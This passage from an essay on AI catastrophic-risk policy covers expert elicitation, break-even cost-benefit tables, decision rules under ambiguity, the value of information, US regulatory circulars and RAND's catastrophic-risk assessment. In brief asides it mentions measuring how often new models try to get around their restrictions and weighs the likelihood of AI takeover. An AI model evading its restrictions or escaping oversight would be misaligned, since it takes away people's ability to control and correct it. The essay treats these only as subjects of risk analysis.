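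The weights can be very unequal. Suppose experts answer ten seed questions. For one expert, two of the true answers fall outside her ranges, one on each side, and four fall in each of the two middle ranges. Her calibration score is 0.83. A colleague whose ranges miss six of the ten answers, three on each side, scores 0.002. If their ranges were equally narrow, her weight would be more than 400 times his, and his opinion would barely affect the combined distribution.

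Seed questions about AI technology are easy to write, such as how a model about to be released will score on a particular test, or how many chips a company sold last quarter. But the answers show who understands the pace of AI progress, while the two camps disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do, and no question about that has a settled answer. The tournament's results also suggest that weighting experts by accuracy would change the average little. Accuracy on its resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, and when weights are unrelated to the estimates, the weighted average is close to the unweighted one.

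Seed questions might work better for intermediate steps that evaluators can measure within months, such as how often a new model tries to get around its restrictions in a standard test. A performance-weighted panel could then help estimate one step of a chain like Carlsmith's, though the later steps would remain guesses.

### When expert judgement entered a regulatory analysis

Expert probabilities have already played a part in an expensive American regulation. Fine particles in the air, mostly from burning fuel, shorten lives, and preventing these deaths accounts for most of the monetary benefit of many air-quality rules. By the mid-2000s, large studies had examined the link, but each had weaknesses, and the statistical error reported in a single study understated the real uncertainty. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore had interviewers ask 12 leading specialists how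 much adult mortality would fall if particle levels fell slightly, and how likely it was that particles cause the deaths. Ten put the chance of a causal link at 90 percent or more, and the other two put it at 70 and 35 percent.

When the EPA analysed stricter particle standards in 2006, it calculated the benefits separately from each of 12 experts' answers instead of merging them. The benefits ranged from under 10 billion dollars a year to more than 70 billion, while the costs were around 5 billion. The benefits exceeded the costs even on the most sceptical expert's view, so the agency didn't need to decide which expert was right.

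AI differs from this case in two important ways. The particle experts were interpreting studies that followed hundreds of thousands of people, and nothing similar exists for AI. Their disagreement also changed the estimated benefits by a factor of less than ten, which wasn't enough to reverse the decision.

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many expert elicitations, sets out conditions for good practice in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014). He regards elicitation as a supplement to research, worth doing only if the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision. He says organisers should test and revise their questions beforehand, ask for numbers instead of words such as "likely", and help experts consider all the relevant evidence, including evidence against their first answer. Morgan also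 warns that on some subjects, people can know a great deal and still have no basis for predictions. When experts disagree about how the world works, he advises against automatically combining their answers. It is often better to run the analysis separately for each view and see whether the difference affects the decision, as the EPA did.

The survey of AI researchers falls well short of these standards, since most respondents spent a few minutes on the extinction question. The adversarial collaboration comes much closer, because its participants discussed their views for weeks and gave written reasons. But careful procedure can't supply predictive knowledge, and Morgan's doubt about whether such knowledge exists on a given subject applies to both studies.

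### Break-even analysis

After running the analysis separately for each camp, a planner can calculate how high the probability of catastrophe would have to be for a programme's benefits to exceed its costs, and then see which experts' estimates are above that level.

Suppose the United States spends 0.1 percent of GDP a year on AI safety for ten years. That is about 31 billion dollars a year, or 310 billion in total. If everyone in a population of 330 million dies in the catastrophe, and each life is worth 10 million dollars, the loss is 3,300 trillion dollars. If the programme removes a share e of the risk, the break-even probability is

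310 billion / (e × 3,300 trillion)

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even chance of extinction within the decade | Break-even chance of an event that kills one person in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.019 percent | 0.19 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.094 percent | 0.94 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.94 percent | 9.4 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 9.4 percent | 94 percent |

If the programme is 10 percent effective, it is worth its cost when the risk of extinction is at least 0.1 percent, a third of Jones's figure. Both pooled figures for the adversarial collaboration, 1.4 and 0.2 percent, pass this test if the catastrophe kills everyone, so the choice of average doesn't affect the decision. If the programme is 1 percent effective, only the ordinary average, 1.4 percent, passes. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the programme would remove about 0.4 percent of the risk and the break-even probability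 would be about 2.5 percent, so neither average would pass.

By the same formula, the concerned camp, with a risk estimate of 2.8 percent, should support the programme if it removes at least 0.33 percent of the danger. The sceptics, with an estimate of 0.015 percent, should support it only if it removes about 60 percent. Break-even analysis doesn't produce agreement on programmes that fall between these thresholds, and most realistic programmes probably do. But it does give the two sides a more specific subject to argue about, the programme's effectiveness, which is at least partly open to research.

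The table leaves out discounting, foreign lives, and any AI benefits the programme would delay. Including foreign lives would lower the break-even probability, and including delayed benefits would raise it.

### Planning for the worst case

A planner might refuse to average at all, on the grounds that she has no basis for the weights. Lashkari writes down the standard rule for someone who dislikes ambiguity, maxmin expected utility:

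max over actions a of [ min over π in Π of ( π(a) × u_catastrophe(a) + (1 − π(a)) × u_no catastrophe(a) ) ]

Here Π is the set of probabilities she considers plausible. For each action, she works out how well it would do under the worst probability in the set. She then picks the action whose worst case is best.

If the planner is unsure only about the size of the danger, the worst probability is always the highest one, so she acts as if the most alarmed expert in her set were certainly right. Using the two camps' medians, she would plan for a 2.8 percent risk over the coming decade and ignore the sceptics entirely. If she then added a single forecaster who says 50 percent, her budget would depend on that person's estimate alone. The dispute becomes one about whose estimates to include, which the rule does not help settle.

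The worst-case rule gives an even odder result when the decision-maker is also unsure whether safety spending works. The worst case is then a high risk and a programme that achieves nothing, so every dollar spent is wasted and the best budget under the rule is zero. Without this second doubt, she would choose the budget justified by the most alarmed expert's estimate.

Minimax regret, a related rule, avoids this reversal. The planner's regret is how much worse her choice turns out than the best choice she could have made had she known the truth. She picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the programme above removes between 0 and 10 percent of the risk. If she funds it and it proves useless, she regrets 310 billion dollars. If she doesn't fund it, and the concerned camp is right and the programme would have worked, she regrets about 9 trillion. So she funds it.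 When a programme might be useless, the rule favours funding it if the best-case benefit is more than twice the cost. The rule still depends on the extremes of the range, so someone could justify almost any programme by imagining a large enough benefit.

### Fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman gave a different reason for large budgets in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He argued that cost-benefit analysis can break down when the probability of outcomes doesn't fall quickly enough as they get worse, which statisticians call a fat tail.

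Suppose that each further tenfold fall in consumption is ten times less likely than the last. People might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up with a tenth of today's consumption, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hundredth, and so on. If the curvature of utility is 2, as in Jones's baseline, an extra dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone who is ten times poorer. Each step down is ten times less likely but makes an extra dollar a hundred times as valuable, so it adds ten times as much to the dollar's expected value as the step before, and the total grows without limit. Taken literally, this result implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to guarantee a little consumption in the worst worlds. Weitzman called it the dismal theorem.

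He took the result to mean that the answer a cost-benefit analysis gives depends heavily on how one treats the extreme outcomes, including how much one values the survival of civilisation, and that an analysis which leaves them out without saying so is misleading. He didn't conclude that governments should spend everything on the climate.

Replying in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), William Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but showed that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra dollar has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. If either condition fails, the expected loss is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

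In Jones's model of AI risk, the second condition of Weitzman's theorem fails because each person's loss from extinction is fixed at the value of her remaining life. The probability of extinction can't exceed 100 percent, so the expected loss is finite however widely the experts disagree. The theorem therefore gives no reason for unlimited spending on AI safety within that model. It could give one if the analysis included fates worse than death or put no limit on the number of future people. Weitzman's more modest point applies in any case. High estimates with a low chance of being right can account for most of the expected loss, and a median leaves them out.

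### The value of waiting

These rules all treat the decision as final, but a government can revise its plans as it learns. The usual measure of the value of learning is the expected value of perfect information, the most a planner should pay to know the truth before choosing. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) applies this measure to research on global catastrophic risks (GCR), using asteroid and comet impacts as an example. It considers research both on the size of a risk and on how well the options for reducing it would work.

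A planner can apply the idea to the 310-billion-dollar programme. Suppose it removes 1 percent of the risk and she thinks each camp is equally likely to be right. If the concerned camp is right, the programme gains about 620 billion dollars after costs. If the sceptics are right, it loses about 305 billion. Suppose also that research will show in three years which camp is right, and that the programme's costs and benefits are spread evenly over the decade.

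| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Fund the programme for all ten years, whatever the research finds | 160 billion dollars |
| Wait three years, then fund it only if the concerned camp is right | 220 billion dollars |
| Start now, and stop after three years if the sceptics are right | 270 billion dollars |

Learning immediately whether the sceptics are right would be worth about 150 billion dollars, half of what the planner would otherwise waste if they are. Starting at once with the option to stop is better than waiting, which is better than committing for ten years. Doubt about the probability is therefore a weak reason to delay spending that a government can easily reverse.

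Real research would settle much less than the example assumes, as the adversarial collaboration's best questions for 2030 suggest. Programmes are also harder to stop than it assumes once people have built careers on them.

The argument changes when the choice is whether to deploy AI, because a society that depends on a technology may be unable to give it up. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that raises productivity across many sectors but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time. In the model, the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and faster as people become more confident that it is safe. If the damage from misuse is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies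 that don't bear all the damage from a disaster adopt the technology inefficiently, and a rule that treats all sectors alike helps but generally doesn't solve the problem.

However, people learn very little about extinction risk from the absence of a disaster. Gradual adoption would help much more if people used the time for tests and monitoring, or if smaller accidents revealed how the systems fail. Lashkari suggests a version in which a planner chooses the pace of AI and the spending on safety in each period, and both choices affect what she knows in the next. This is closer to the decision governments face than Jones's single choice, but it requires even more numbers that nobody has.

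### What US rules require

American agencies have instructions for making decisions when experts disagree, although the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote them for more familiar hazards. Circular A-4 covers the analysis of regulations. OMB issued it in 2003, revised it in 2023, and restored the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

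Under the 2003 text, an agency should carry out a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule has economic effects of a billion dollars a year or more, and it can use expert judgement to fill gaps in the data. If the agency can't quantify an important benefit, the circular recommends a break-even (or threshold) analysis, which works out how small the benefit could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The agency can also consider delaying a rule to collect better data, provided it accounts for the costs of delay. An agency that wanted to regulate AI could therefore publish a calculation like the one above without endorsing any p(doom).

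Jones mainly proposes spending, not regulation, and Circular A-94 is the relevant document for federal programmes. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked the 2023 version of that circular too and reinstated the 1992 version. The 1992 version calls for expected values, which favours the ordinary average over the median, and for a discount rate of 7 percent a year.

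Discounting would seldom change the decision. Suppose a programme is 10 percent effective, its spending takes place over ten years, and the catastrophe would come at the end. A discount rate of 7 percent raises the break-even probability from 0.094 to 0.13 percent, and a rate of 2 percent, the default in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, raises it to 0.10 percent. These changes are small compared with the gap between the two camps' estimates, which differ by a factor of well over a hundred.

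Circular A-4 discusses the research on the value of a life but leaves the choice of value to the agencies, so their figures differ somewhat. It tells them to focus on benefits to people in the United States, which means the main result excludes the roughly eight billion people elsewhere whom an AI safety programme might also save.

An agency may not always need to show that a rule's benefits exceed its costs. National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026) describes a rule that the Department of Transportation issued in April 2026 about its own procedures. Each new regulation needs either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why its expected impact or the safety need makes one unnecessary. The department can also issue a rule whose measured costs exceed its benefits if it explains why. This applies to transport, not to AI in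 general, but it shows that US practice leaves room for judgement when the numbers are poor.

### The assessment that Congress ordered

In 2022, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. RAND, a research organisation, carried it out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards and estimates their likelihood "where feasible". It puts the yearly chance of a supereruption at about 1 in 15,000, or 0.07 percent over a decade. For AI, it gives no probability of its own and calls the likelihood of a catastrophe "deeply uncertain".

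They mean by this that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the main forces interact, which probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. They mention several surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 2 to 5 percent, but treat them as evidence of opinion in the field and as a reason for more research. They expect structured elicitation to fall short for risks this new, and say they would have low confidence in a probability from any source for the foreseeable future. They also think that ranking such different hazards by a single number would obscure more information than it provided.

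Willis and colleagues describe how each catastrophe might unfold, which parts of the sequence people understand, and where someone could intervene. Planners can then test a proposed measure against different scenarios and revise it until it works reasonably well in all of them. For AI, the measures include human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a system that causes harm, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. The assessment lists no measures for recovering from an AI catastrophe because it is too unclear what one would look like.

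This approach avoids overstating the evidence, but it doesn't show a budget office whether human oversight deserves a million dollars or a hundred billion. The assessment's verbal judgements are also hard to use. For example, Willis and colleagues consider AI about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are, a likelihood they say "seems high as it is".

They are also less agnostic about AI takeover than their method suggests. They call its likelihood over a century unknowable, yet find "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. A hurried reader could mistake this for a finding that the risk is close to zero. A footnote elsewhere in the assessment warns that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability. The judgement also dates from 2024, when AI systems were much less capable than they are now.

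Break-even analysis could help by showing how much a measure must reduce the risk to justify its cost. If maintaining the ability to withdraw a harmful system costs 1 billion dollars a year for ten years, and each life is valued at 10 million dollars, the measure breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction in that decade by 0.0003 percentage points, or about 1 in 330,000. That is 2 percent of the risk for someone who accepts the sceptics' estimate of 0.015 percent, and about a hundredth of 1 percent of the risk for someone who accepts the concerned camp's 2.8 percent. Both could support the measure without agreeing on how dangerous AI is, which is much harder to imagine for a budget of 1 percent of GDP a year.
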